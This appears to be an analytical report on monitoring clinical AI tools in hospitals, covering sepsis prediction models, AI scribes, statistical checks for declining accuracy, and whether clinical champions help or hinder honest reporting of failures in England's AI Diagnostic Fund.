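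Sumner and colleagues regard these difficulties as limitations of the technology rather than technical failures. That is reasonable during a pilot, but a Cantonese-speaking patient may still get a worse note. The study does not report error rates for each language. Until it has retested the scribe in Hokkien and Cantonese, the hospital could limit the tool to languages in which it works well.

The scribe's users also changed as it spread. By August 2025, nurses made up 30% of its 1,048 users and doctors only 9%. Another 43% were administrative and ancillary staff, who mostly used it for meeting minutes. By February 2026 it had 3,919 users. The team measured accuracy in the second and fourth cycles, but not in the cycle devoted to nurses. A mistake in a nursing note could hurt a patient, which is unlikely with a mistake in meeting minutes.

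Clinicians correct MediVoice's drafts before copying them into the medical record, so the final notes may be good even if the drafts are poor. This is the same problem as with the nurses at Duke. Sumner and colleagues recommend an audit trail of who entered, revised and signed off each text. The hospital could use it to count the corrections and see which users or languages needed the most.

### Why results from different sites are hard to combine

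Suppose one hospital uses the original threshold from the invented example and another uses the higher one, with 1,000 admissions each. Together they flag 195 patients, 65 of them correctly, and miss 35. The combined sensitivity is 65% and the positive predictive value is 33%, but neither hospital's tool performs like this. If both kept every patient's risk score, analysts could recalculate the results at a common threshold.

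Even that would not be enough if the hospitals defined the outcome differently. Dutta and colleagues judged the same predictions by three established definitions of sepsis and obtained AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUROC also depended on which patients were included. Under the definition used to train the model, it was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The higher figure includes many people who went home from the emergency department, few of whom had sepsis.

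Workflows can also affect which errors are noticed. In the NHS project on spinal fractures, Vijjhalwar and colleagues found that when the software detected a fracture the original radiology report had not mentioned, only one of the five hospitals routinely reported the case to its meeting for learning from errors. Comparing the hospitals by the number of cases discussed at such meetings would make that hospital look the worst because it was the most open about missed fractures.

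With a shared record such as FRAME, analysts would at least know which versions of a tool they were comparing. But Stirman and colleagues warn against confusing the effect of a change with the effect of whatever prompted it. If hospitals with sicker patients choose lower thresholds, a simple comparison could make low thresholds look dangerous. Sites also tend to change several things at once, and separating their effects may require a very large sample.

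### When a change alters the intended use

A medical device's intended use covers what it is for, which patients it suits, who should use it and what part it plays in their decisions. Adjusting a threshold within the manufacturer's limits probably would not change the intended use, but using the device for a different condition or patient group, or removing a required human check, probably would. In those cases, the hospital should ask the manufacturer or regulator whether the existing approval still applies.

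The fracture software in the NHS project, a certified medical device, checks scans for vertebrae that have lost more than 25% of their height, and a clinician confirms each finding. If a hospital started treating a scan without an alert as proof that the spine was normal, it would be using the software for a different purpose, even though the code hadn't changed.

At Duke, the team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support, not a diagnostic device. Clinicians had to weigh its output against other information, and a doctor had to confirm each case before the patient moved to the treatment list. If the hospital had later let nurses start antibiotics based on an alert alone, it would have removed part of the basis for that classification.

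In England, NHS standards require both the developer and the hospital to keep a hazard log, which lists clinical risks and how to manage them. A hospital could record each local adaptation in its log, along with the results of retesting. Only two of the five hospitals in the fracture project asked for a hazard log during information governance approval, though other departments may have kept one.

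## How does a hospital find out that a model has become unreliable?

To find out whether a model still works, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to a large number of patients. Logging every change to the model is not enough. The comparison takes time, and its result can mislead, because clinicians who respond to an alert may prevent the event that the model predicted. Hospitals can also watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a change in the data the model receives, but these are less certain.

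### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital can use a very inaccurate model every day without noticing the problem. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the poor performance of the first Epic sepsis model went unrecognised in routine use before researchers evaluated it independently.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the past records of 27,697 patients in Michigan, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates stays with sepsis from those without, was substantially lower than Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in roughly 7,000 stays, and 88% of these were false alarms.

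Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so some of its alerts may have come after a doctor already suspected an infection. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

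Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | Version 2, four health systems, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
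| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Specificity | 83% | 83% to 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 13% to 26% |

The two studies used different patients and methods, but the second ran both versions on the same visits, and the new version did better at every site. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what the researchers found. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different number of alerts.

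Version 2 still produces many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model is also unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has not had a blood count. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

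### What to monitor

No single measure would reveal every kind of failure.

| What the hospital monitors | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing values, new codes, a different mix of patients | A change in what the same data imply about risk |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Worse ranking of patients by risk | Predicted risks that are all too high or too low |
| Calibration | Predicted risks that no longer match event rates | Errors that cancel out on average |
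| Clinicians' responses | Ignored alerts and slow reactions | Whether the alerts were correct |
| Patient outcomes | Patients doing better or worse | Whether the model is the reason |
| Differences between patient groups | Lower accuracy for some patients | Failures in groups too small to measure |

Checking a model's inputs can give the earliest warning, because the hospital does not have to wait for patient outcomes. A search for impossible values would have found the zeros that the record system entered for missing vital signs before the PRECISE trial. Davis and colleagues also suggest tracking outside changes, such as new clinical guidelines and data standards. But they point out that a change in inputs may not affect accuracy enough to matter.

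*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for imaging tools that signals in real time when confidence in the AI's output is low. A radiologist could then look more closely at that scan. The method would be less useful against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

A simple way to check a model's calibration is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts 18 deteriorations among 900 low-risk patients and 32 among 100 high-risk patients, but 30 of the low-risk patients and 20 of the high-risk patients deteriorate. Both totals are 50, so the ratio is the ideal 1, even though the model underestimates the risk for the low-risk group and overestimates it for the high-risk group.

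A change in the ratio can also be hard to interpret. Vanderbilt University Medical Center used the ratio to monitor LACE+, a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. After more than two years without a clear trend, the ratio seemed to fall in the last year of the evaluation. Davis and colleagues explain that the hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have begun to overestimate risk.

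An overall figure can hide a model's poor performance in one group of patients. If 50 patients deteriorate, 40 from a majority group and ten from a minority group, and the model flags 36 of the first group and four of the second, its overall sensitivity is 80%. Its sensitivity is 90% for the majority group but only 40% for the minority group.

Even separate figures for each group will not help if the model predicts the wrong thing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness. Because spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, it selected too few Black patients. A hospital that checked only how well the algorithm predicted spending might have found nothing wrong.

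Hospitals can quickly collect data on how clinicians respond to a model's alerts. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends tracking how often clinicians override alerts and how long they take to act. However, if a ward acts on 95% of its alerts, the model may be excellent, or the staff may be deferring to a poor one.

A hospital may have to wait a long time to learn whether a model's predictions were right. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) suggests using an earlier outcome as a warning. For example, a hospital could check a model that predicts 30-day survival by measuring how well it predicts survival to day 5. This check would miss a model that had become worse only at predicting deaths after day 5.

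### How long a failure takes to show

Suppose the hypothetical hospital, where 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, knows that its model had a sensitivity of 80% at launch. It wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen to 60%. It uses a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of signalling a change when there has been none. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of deteriorating patients it needs is:

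(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 36

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. The square-root terms account for chance variation in sensitivity. Only 5% of patients deteriorate, so the hospital needs 36 ÷ 0.05 = 720 admissions to expect 36 patients who do.

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Deteriorating patients needed | Admissions needed | Extra patients missed by then |
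|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 720 | 7 |
| 70% | 137 | 2,740 | 14 |

If a model's sensitivity falls by half as much, the fall takes almost four times as long to detect, and the model misses about twice as many extra patients before then. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month would need about three weeks to detect the larger fall and nearly three months to detect the smaller one. A ward with 100 admissions a month would need seven months for the larger fall and more than two years for the smaller one.

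These figures are optimistic because they assume the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate the original sensitivity from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 1,640 admissions in each period to detect a fall to 60%, and 5,880 to detect a fall to 70%. Checking a group that makes up a tenth of patients takes ten times as many admissions as checking everyone.

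Positive predictive value is easier to calculate than sensitivity because the hospital has to follow up only the flagged patients, but it can be a slow way to detect missed cases. If sensitivity falls to 60% and the number of false alarms stays the same, positive predictive value falls only from about 30% to 24%. The hospital would need roughly 4,000 admissions to detect this, compared with 720 if it measured sensitivity directly.

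Checking more often produces more false warnings. If a hospital ran a separate test at the 5% significance level every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year, even if the model never changed. A stricter test would reduce that risk but take longer to detect a real fall in performance. In very large hospital groups, a statistical test may detect a change too small to matter to patients, as Davis and colleagues note, so these groups also have to decide how large a fall they would act on.

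Small hospitals could combine their data. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, describe a registry in which the American College of Radiology collects results for certain AI tools and reports back to each participating organisation. The separate reports are important because a combined figure can hide a decline at one hospital. If ten equally large hospitals each had a sensitivity of 80% and one fell to 60%, the combined figure would fall only to 78%.

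### Why a model that works can look worse

The calculation above assumes that the records show which patients would have deteriorated, but they may not if the alerts lead to effective treatment. In the earlier example, treatment prevented 20 of the 50 deteriorations, so sensitivity appeared to fall from 80% to 67%.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. In one simulation, the model's true accuracy stayed constant while its alerts led to more treatment. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and positive predictive value about 65% too low, both in relative terms. A hospital could abandon a good model because of such figures.

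The hospital could also make the opposite mistake and keep a model that has got worse. It would measure the same 67% sensitivity whether a good model was preventing deteriorations or the model had got worse and the treatment did nothing, so someone who wants to keep the tool can always choose the first explanation.

If the hospital withheld alerts for a random selection of patients, their outcomes would show whether the model had become unreliable, because nobody would have treated them in response to it. But some of these patients might be harmed. To detect a fall in sensitivity to 60%, the hospital would have to withhold alerts during 720 admissions. If treatment would have prevented deterioration in half of the correctly flagged patients, between 11 and 14 more patients would deteriorate, depending on whether sensitivity had actually fallen. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding alerts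 hard to justify once the tool has become part of standard care.

Hospitals can also monitor patient outcomes instead of the model's accuracy. This avoids withholding anything, but death rates may stay the same even when the model is accurate, because clinicians distrust it or the available treatment is poor. Death rates may also fall for unrelated reasons, such as the end of the flu season.

Developers can instead include treatment as an input to the model. But doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with high risk and then predict even more deteriorations that the treatment prevents.

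Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many deteriorations the alerts prevented and adding them back. The estimate is based on how much more often patients received treatment after launch and how well the treatment works. In the example, adding back 20 deteriorations gives a total of 50, of which the model flagged 40, so the corrected sensitivity is 80%. If analysts underestimated the number prevented and added back only 10, they would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 22%, instead of the true 80% and 30%.

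The correction worked well in simulations, but in a real hospital nobody can prove that the estimate of the treatment's effect is unbiased. The method also applies only to models that make one prediction per patient or visit, so it doesn't apply to the second Epic sepsis model, which calculates a new score every 15 minutes.

One of the usual measures, how often patients deteriorate without an alert, needs no correction if the model influences care only through its alerts. The treatment that alerts prompt does not affect these patients. In the example, 10 patients in every 1,000 admissions deteriorate without an alert, however well the treatment works. If the model's sensitivity fell to 60%, the number would rise to 20. The hospital could detect this doubling in roughly 1,000 admissions, without withholding any alerts. A rise could also mean that patients in general were sicker, so the hospital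 would need to check for that too.

Alerts can distort the records in the other direction. The four-site study of the second Epic model counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. The researchers thought this probably had little effect, because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one.

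### Complaints and incident reports

Hospitals have long relied on user complaints to learn that a model needs attention. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) argue in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* that complaints should be the last resort, because patients may be at risk until somebody notices the problem, and staff who have lost trust in a model are hard to win back. They also want hospitals to prepare for planned changes. If a hospital knows that a software update will rename a field in the record, it can reconnect the model to that field in advance.

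Complaints can reveal faults that accuracy figures don't show. For example, a model may predict deterioration as well as before, but its alerts now arrive too late to help because working routines have changed.

Ordinary incident reporting works less well for AI. Joyce and colleagues explain that patients and families often spot safety problems, but most AI tools are invisible to them. Staff may not know that AI was involved either, or may blame something else. Duke Health, the health system that developed Sepsis Watch, has added an AI flag to its normal incident reporting form. When someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team join the investigation.

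The flag should help Duke recognise AI's part in the incidents that staff report. It will not reveal cases in which a patient deteriorated without an alert unless someone realises there should have been one. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it may rise as staff learn about the flag.

### How many hospitals check their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they test at least some of them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2024 national survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI. The table covers the hospitals that reported using it.

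| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing had become more thorough in a year. In 2023, only 63% of these hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and 44% had tested them for bias. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely than others to run these tests.

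The figures probably overstate somewhat how much hospitals check their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, usually through the person who knew most about their computer systems, and hospitals that do little monitoring may have been less willing to take part. A hospital could also truthfully report testing a model for accuracy if it had calculated a single AUROC before launch.

Three-quarters of the hospitals said more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. This could mean that several people look for problems, or that each expects someone else to do it. Joyce and colleagues say hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual tools.

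### Checking AI scribes

These methods do not work for AI scribes, which 73% of American hospitals used in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). A scribe does not predict events, so a hospital cannot calculate its sensitivity by checking predictions against the records.

To check an AI scribe, a hospital can have a clinician compare a random sample of notes with recordings or transcripts of the consultations. The clinician should review both the scribe's draft and the note that the doctor signed. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a serious error and doctors correct 15 of them, leaving five in the signed notes. If 40 of 100 drafts later contain a serious error and doctors correct 35, five signed notes will still contain one. A reviewer who checked only the signed notes would miss that the scribe had got worse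 and that patients now depended more on their doctors' proofreading.

Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, suggests checking an AI scribe in stages. Reviewers would first count wrongly transcribed words for each language, accent and dialect, then check whether statements were attributed to the right speaker, and finally check whether the note left out anything clinically important. The last stage is essential because a word count gives every error the same weight, even one that reverses the meaning, such as dropping the "no" from "no chest pain".

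Few health systems have published checks of the notes that AI scribes write. Ekstrom examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in real use. None had analysed results by language and demographic group or systematically compared the scribe's notes with notes written by people. Five had measured time savings or other gains in efficiency. Ekstrom selected the six as illustrations, and health systems may have run checks without publishing them. The few existing error analyses found frequent omissions and lower accuracy in more complex consultations. A sample of mostly routine visits would therefore make a scribe look safer than it is.

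Checking a small sample of notes leaves the error rate very uncertain. If reviewers find serious errors in five of 100 notes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If they find none, it could still be as high as 3%, or 30 notes a day in a health system that produces 1,000. At 15 minutes a note, checking 100 notes takes 25 hours of a clinician's time. The hospital also has to keep the recordings until the reviewers have finished, which requires rules on patients' consent and privacy. A recording also cannot show whether the note correctly describes a rash that the doctor saw but never mentioned aloud.

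## Do champion-led rollouts help or hinder honest monitoring?

Evidence on whether champions help or hinder the reporting of an AI tool's failures is indirect and mixed. To test this directly, researchers would have to compare similar hospitals with and without champions and check independently how many failures occurred. None of the 35 studies that Santos and colleagues reviewed did this for any innovation. The evaluators of England's AI Diagnostic Fund, a national programme for chest imaging, asked about both champions and monitoring but did not test whether one affected the other. Champions can win money and staff time for evaluation, and they give colleagues someone to tell about errors, but they can also end up controlling what managers learn about the tool.

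One of the 35 studies comes close to addressing this question and shows why it is hard to answer. Foster and colleagues followed 1,174 hospitals in the United States and Puerto Rico, using a combined score for ten kinds of harm, such as readmissions. Some hospitals had "improvement fellows", a group that included champions. Santos and colleagues count the study as positive because reported harm fell, but the hospitals reported the harm themselves. Suppose a hospital has 100 harmful events a month and reports 50 of them. If it later reports 40, it may have prevented 20 events and still be reporting half, or it may still have 100 events and be reporting fewer. Only an independent check, such as a review of randomly chosen records, could distinguish these possibilities.

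### How champions can help

An influential champion can make evaluation more likely. Westrick and colleagues (2009) surveyed 104 American pharmacies that gave vaccinations in-house. They distinguished strategic champions, who secured resources and support, from operational champions, who ran the service day to day. Pharmacies whose respondents rated the strategic champion as more effective were more likely to have formally evaluated the service (regression coefficient 0.26, p = 0.038). Operational champions showed no significant association with evaluation.

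This evidence is weak. Santos and colleagues report that the survey measured formal evaluation with a single yes-or-no question and that most respondents were managers. A "yes" does not show whether anyone looked for errors or acted on them. The survey was done at one point in time, so pharmacies that had already evaluated their service may have found it easier to win resources. The result could also be due to chance, because testing two types of champion at a 5% threshold each gives a nearly 10% probability of at least one false positive.

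The distinction is still useful to a hospital installing an AI tool, because a nurse who shows colleagues how to acknowledge an alert probably can't assign an analyst to check it, while a medical director might be able to.

Champions can also encourage staff to check whether a practice is still needed. Zavalkoff and colleagues studied a Canadian children's intensive care unit where a champion wrote a protocol for urinary catheters and audited their use. A new policy also required staff to discuss every day whether each patient still needed a catheter. Santos and colleagues count the result as favouring the champion, but the champion and the policy were introduced together, so nobody can separate their effects. The champion both promoted the practice and measured it, which would normally be a concern. However, the researchers took their figures from the hospital's surveillance database, and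 the practice involved questioning something already in use. The champion of an AI alert could similarly ask at a regular meeting whether the ward still needs it.

Champions also give colleagues someone to talk to. A doctor who sees an odd result may not know whether the software is faulty, the data feed has failed or they have misread the screen. Many people would not fill in an incident form for a suspicion, but they might mention it to a colleague who knows the tool. One of Dong and colleagues' interviewees observed that some nurses prefer to take problems to peers. A champion is a peer who also knows whom to call about a problem.

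### How champions can hinder

Whether those conversations improve monitoring depends on what the champion does next. Suppose independent audits find 100 errors in an AI tool's output on each of three wards, and staff on each ward notice 50 of them.

| | No champion | Champion who passes on everything | Champion who passes on a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the tool's output | 100 | 100 | 100 |
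| Errors staff notice | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors staff mention to anyone | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors the safety committee learns of | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Staff on the third ward speak up three times as often as staff on the first, but the committee learns no more. The champion may have had honest reasons for not passing on the missing 20 errors. Some may have looked like user mistakes, and the champion may have sorted out others on the spot. But if the same fault appears once on each of 20 wards, each champion may dismiss it as a one-off, while a committee that saw all 20 reports might recognise a pattern.

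Half of the errors go unnoticed on each of the three wards, so even a perfect champion could not replace an audit. AI adds to the difficulty because, as Joyce and colleagues described, staff may not realise that software played any part in an incident.

Incentives can make a champion less willing to pass on bad news. In a rollout with onboarding targets, like the Cleveland Clinic's, a champion who reports a serious fault may slow the onboarding that everyone is tracking. Some champions may also want to keep problems within their own team, since Hendy and Barlow found that champions of remote care felt threatened when asked to share their work.

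Korall and colleagues surveyed 529 staff in 13 Canadian care homes about hip protectors, which are padded undergarments that cushion a fall. Staff who said their home had a champion were more committed to hip protectors, and those who knew of a resident who had broken a hip while wearing one were less committed. Neither result shows whether a champion makes staff less likely to mention a broken hip. Researchers studying an AI tool could ask whether users who have seen it fail are more forgiving where there is a champion.

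Champions can also influence what outsiders learn about a tool. Phillips, in *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, describes the results of one hospital's AI tool as "phenomenal" and attributes this view to radiographers and members of the team that deployed it. They know the tool well and may be right, but they have a stake in its success, so a hospital thinking of buying it would want to hear from someone who does not.

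### England's AI Diagnostic Fund before launch

In 2023, NHS England committed £21 million to AI tools for chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. Phase 1 of the evaluation covered choosing the tools and preparing to use them. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) report on ten of the networks and look more closely at six trusts within them. Between March and September 2024, they conducted 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

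Most networks used the tools to move urgent scans up the queue and to flag possible signs of lung cancer. The tools did not make decisions on their own, and staff were supposed to read each scan themselves before looking at the AI's results.

NHS England had expected hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 of the 66 trusts had done so by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025. Because of these delays, the researchers could not study everyday use in phase 1, so they had little chance to see how staff dealt with errors.

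Six networks stressed the importance of clinical champions, who understood both medicine and AI and could steer the project through local approvals. The full report on this phase, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), adds that champions kept the work moving when staff had competing priorities and helped to engage their colleagues. These tasks all help to get a tool into use. A hospital that also wants its champions to collect error reports would have to tell them so and give them time to do it.

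Eight networks used super users to train other staff. The supplier's staff led the super-user training session that the researchers observed. They demonstrated the tool on the hospital's own system, explained the bar that shows the AI's confidence, and showed how to record whether the clinician agreed with the AI. They also emphasised that the human reading comes first and takes precedence. The researchers observed very little of the training, so suppliers may not have led it everywhere.

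On this evidence, training by a supplier can do more than promote the product. It taught staff how to record a disagreement, which honest monitoring requires. But senior clinicians wanted to know who would be accountable if a condition went undetected, and Ramsay and colleagues found that the training did not address this. Some staff still lacked confidence after the training and would have liked more practice on real cases. Super users who teach their colleagues are likely to pass on these gaps.

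In some trusts, super users also tested the tool before other staff used it. This makes sense for catching technical faults but, like a pilot with volunteers, it is a poor guide to how ordinary users would react to a wrong result.

### The missing data

NHS England tried to build monitoring into the programme. Networks had to submit "benefits metrics" before launch and at intervals afterwards, and NHS England released funds only after receiving the first set. Seven of the ten networks had trouble supplying these data quickly. Several measures required staff to combine records from more than one computer system, which many trusts could not do automatically.

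When Ramsay and colleagues examined the submissions, eight of 11 networks had sent baseline data, some of it with blank fields. The measures also covered cancer outcomes poorly. To find out whether a tool helps doctors detect cancer earlier, a hospital has to link its radiology records to cancer registrations, and not every trust could do this.

Hospitals also struggled to track disagreements between the AI and human readers. Ramsay and colleagues suggest following up patients whose scans the two classified differently, but warn that these data are difficult to capture in routine use. A hospital may therefore be unable to count disagreements a year later, even if its radiologists learned in training how to record them.

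The networks that coped better had dedicated data staff or help from regional innovation bodies, so clinicians did not have to collect the figures themselves. One of the three networks studied in depth gathered the data centrally, while its trusts carried out their own audits.

### After launch: content staff and weak monitoring

For phase 2, described in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to study trusts that were already using AI, three in depth and up to nine others more lightly. Trusts that had given up on their tool before launch could not take part. The researchers invited trusts to volunteer and chose the three partly because they seemed likely to supply good data, so these were probably better at monitoring than most.

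Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, reports that staff were positive overall about the AI. They valued it for deciding which scans to read first and found a second pair of eyes reassuring. One evaluator was most surprised by this goodwill, and another by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. The programme demanded data from hospitals, but the second evaluator said their ability to produce it had seemingly played no part in deciding which sites received funding.

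The AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer, where the evaluators could measure this. If a trust has 200 such images a year, around 20 would stay in the ordinary queue. A radiologist still reads them, but nothing on the screen shows that the AI should have prioritised them. Unless someone compares the final reports with the AI's priorities, staff could go on liking the tool without knowing about these 20 patients.

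Other results varied between trusts. Some followed up more patients after introducing AI and others fewer. The evaluators could not say why, but backlogs, staffing and steps to reduce the AI's risks may have contributed. The tools appeared cost-effective, but the health gains were negligible and the cost data were incomplete. Staff approval is also a poor guide to whether patients benefit. UCLH (2026) announced that AI prioritisation had not sped up lung cancer diagnosis in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five trusts.

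Ramsay and colleagues acknowledge that their phase 1 interviews may have missed team members with less positive views. In another NHS study of chest X-ray software, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, the staff who took part were positive but said that some colleagues had refused to interact with it. Those colleagues may have been stubborn, or they may have had good reasons that the researchers never heard.

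### Why the evaluation cannot show that champions were to blame

The combined figures from the two phases do not support the conclusion that champions generated enthusiasm at the expense of monitoring. Six of the ten networks valued champions and seven struggled to supply data, so between three and six networks must have done both. The table shows what each possible overlap would mean.

| Networks that did both | Struggled, among the 6 that valued champions | Struggled, among the other 4 |
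|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 (50%) | 4 (100%) |
| 4 | 4 (67%) | 3 (75%) |
| 5 | 5 (83%) | 2 (50%) |
| 6 | 6 (100%) | 1 (25%) |

Champions would seem to have improved monitoring if three networks had both champions and data problems, but to have harmed it if six did. Even the true number would prove little with only ten networks. If champions and data problems were unrelated, chance alone would produce the 50% and 100% split about one time in six.

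Another reason for caution is that a network that did not mention champions may still have had some. The difficulties with baseline data also arose before most hospitals had switched the AI on, when there were no failures for a champion to play down. The researchers traced those difficulties to incompatible computer systems and a lack of time and staff.

A shortage of staff could explain both findings. A hospital without a dedicated project manager has to rely on committed clinicians to push a project through on top of their normal work, and it is unlikely to have a spare data analyst either. Champions and poor monitoring would then appear together, but removing the champion would not improve the monitoring and might well make it worse.

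The evaluation does show that hospitals can have respected champions, trained super users and contented staff and still be unable to tell whether their AI tool is working.

### Separating promotion from measurement

The simplest safeguard is to have one person promote the tool and another measure how well it works. The first Epic sepsis model provides some support for this, since it took independent researchers to expose its poor performance. They also had the time and statistical skill that a busy ward lacks, which may have helped.

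In the AI Diagnostic Fund, interviewees welcomed dedicated data staff because they saved clinicians work. Having these staff also separated the job of counting the results from that of persuading colleagues to use the tool, but nobody tested whether this made the reporting more honest.

An analyst who works for the champion's manager is not very independent. It would be better for the analyst to take data directly from the hospital's systems and report to a committee that can pause the tool. A small hospital could share an analyst with others in its network, although the network leaders' reputations may also depend on the project.

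The champion should still see the results, because an outsider can misread them. Ramsay and colleagues expect hospitals to adjust the AI's threshold in the early months to avoid creating too much demand for further scans. An analyst unaware of this change might conclude that the software had suddenly got worse at finding abnormalities. The champion could explain the change, as long as the original figures stayed in the report.

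Separation also does not guarantee a sensible decision. McLeod Health chose the runner-up in its own blind comparison of scribes. That choice may have been reasonable, and the managers at least knew from the comparison what they were giving up.

### Fixing the measures in advance

If a hospital chooses its measures before launch, a champion cannot later pick whichever ones look best. The benefits metrics were an attempt to choose measures in advance on a national scale. At some sites, backlogs and reporting times had begun to improve before the AI was running, because of other changes such as standardised reporting codes. Without baseline data, a champion could have credited the AI with these improvements in good faith.

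Even with funding at stake, three of the programme's 11 networks had not supplied baseline data when the researchers examined the submissions. A hospital could check for this problem before signing a contract by trying to calculate each proposed measure for the previous month. If it cannot calculate one, it needs to fix its data or choose another measure.

The list should include failures as well as benefits. A hospital that tracks only the speed of its reports could miss a rise in suspicious scans that the AI leaves in the ordinary queue. The tools had different purposes in different networks, so one national list would not suit every hospital.

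### A named sceptic, and new champions

Royer proposed an exit champion, who looks for evidence that a project is failing. Hospitals could adapt this idea to AI by naming a sceptic for each tool, although her evidence came only from failed projects at two manufacturers. The role would suit the senior clinicians who asked about accountability in phase 1, but not someone who refuses to open the software, because the job involves studying its results.

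The main danger is that colleagues stop listening to a sceptic who has a reputation for complaining, just as some teams stop listening to a champion they dislike. Giving the sceptic a specific right, such as choosing 50 cases for review every quarter, would help because their influence would not depend on winning arguments.

Replacing champions every year or so might also help, since a new champion did not choose the tool and has less reason to defend it. The evidence on escalation of commitment supports this idea only weakly. The drawbacks are better documented. In the Indian neonatal unit, use of skin-to-skin care fell after the two champions left. A hospital that rotates its champions should let the old and new ones overlap for a few months.

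Rotating champions is less useful if the supplier trains each new one in the same way. Supplier-led training also leaves the hospital dependent on the supplier for its knowledge of the tool, which is a risk because suppliers can go bankrupt, as one did during the programme. Experienced users could teach part of the course and include examples of mistakes the tool has made locally.

### Anonymous reports and automatic records

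Anonymous reporting could protect a junior member of staff who doubts a tool that the head of department admires, so it should make people more willing to report problems. But it works poorly in small groups. If only four super users are testing the software, everyone can guess who complained. Anonymity also makes problems harder to investigate, because nobody can ask the reporter what happened. In confidential reporting, a safety officer knows the reporter's name but the champion does not. This allows follow-up questions and reduces the risk that colleagues will guess who complained.

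Hospitals could also share these reports. The ten networks in phase 1 chose products from only two suppliers, so a product fault at one hospital may well affect others. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* reports that NHS England expected trusts that were further ahead to share their documents and lessons. Trusts could share descriptions of errors in the same way, which might reveal patterns that no single champion would have seen.

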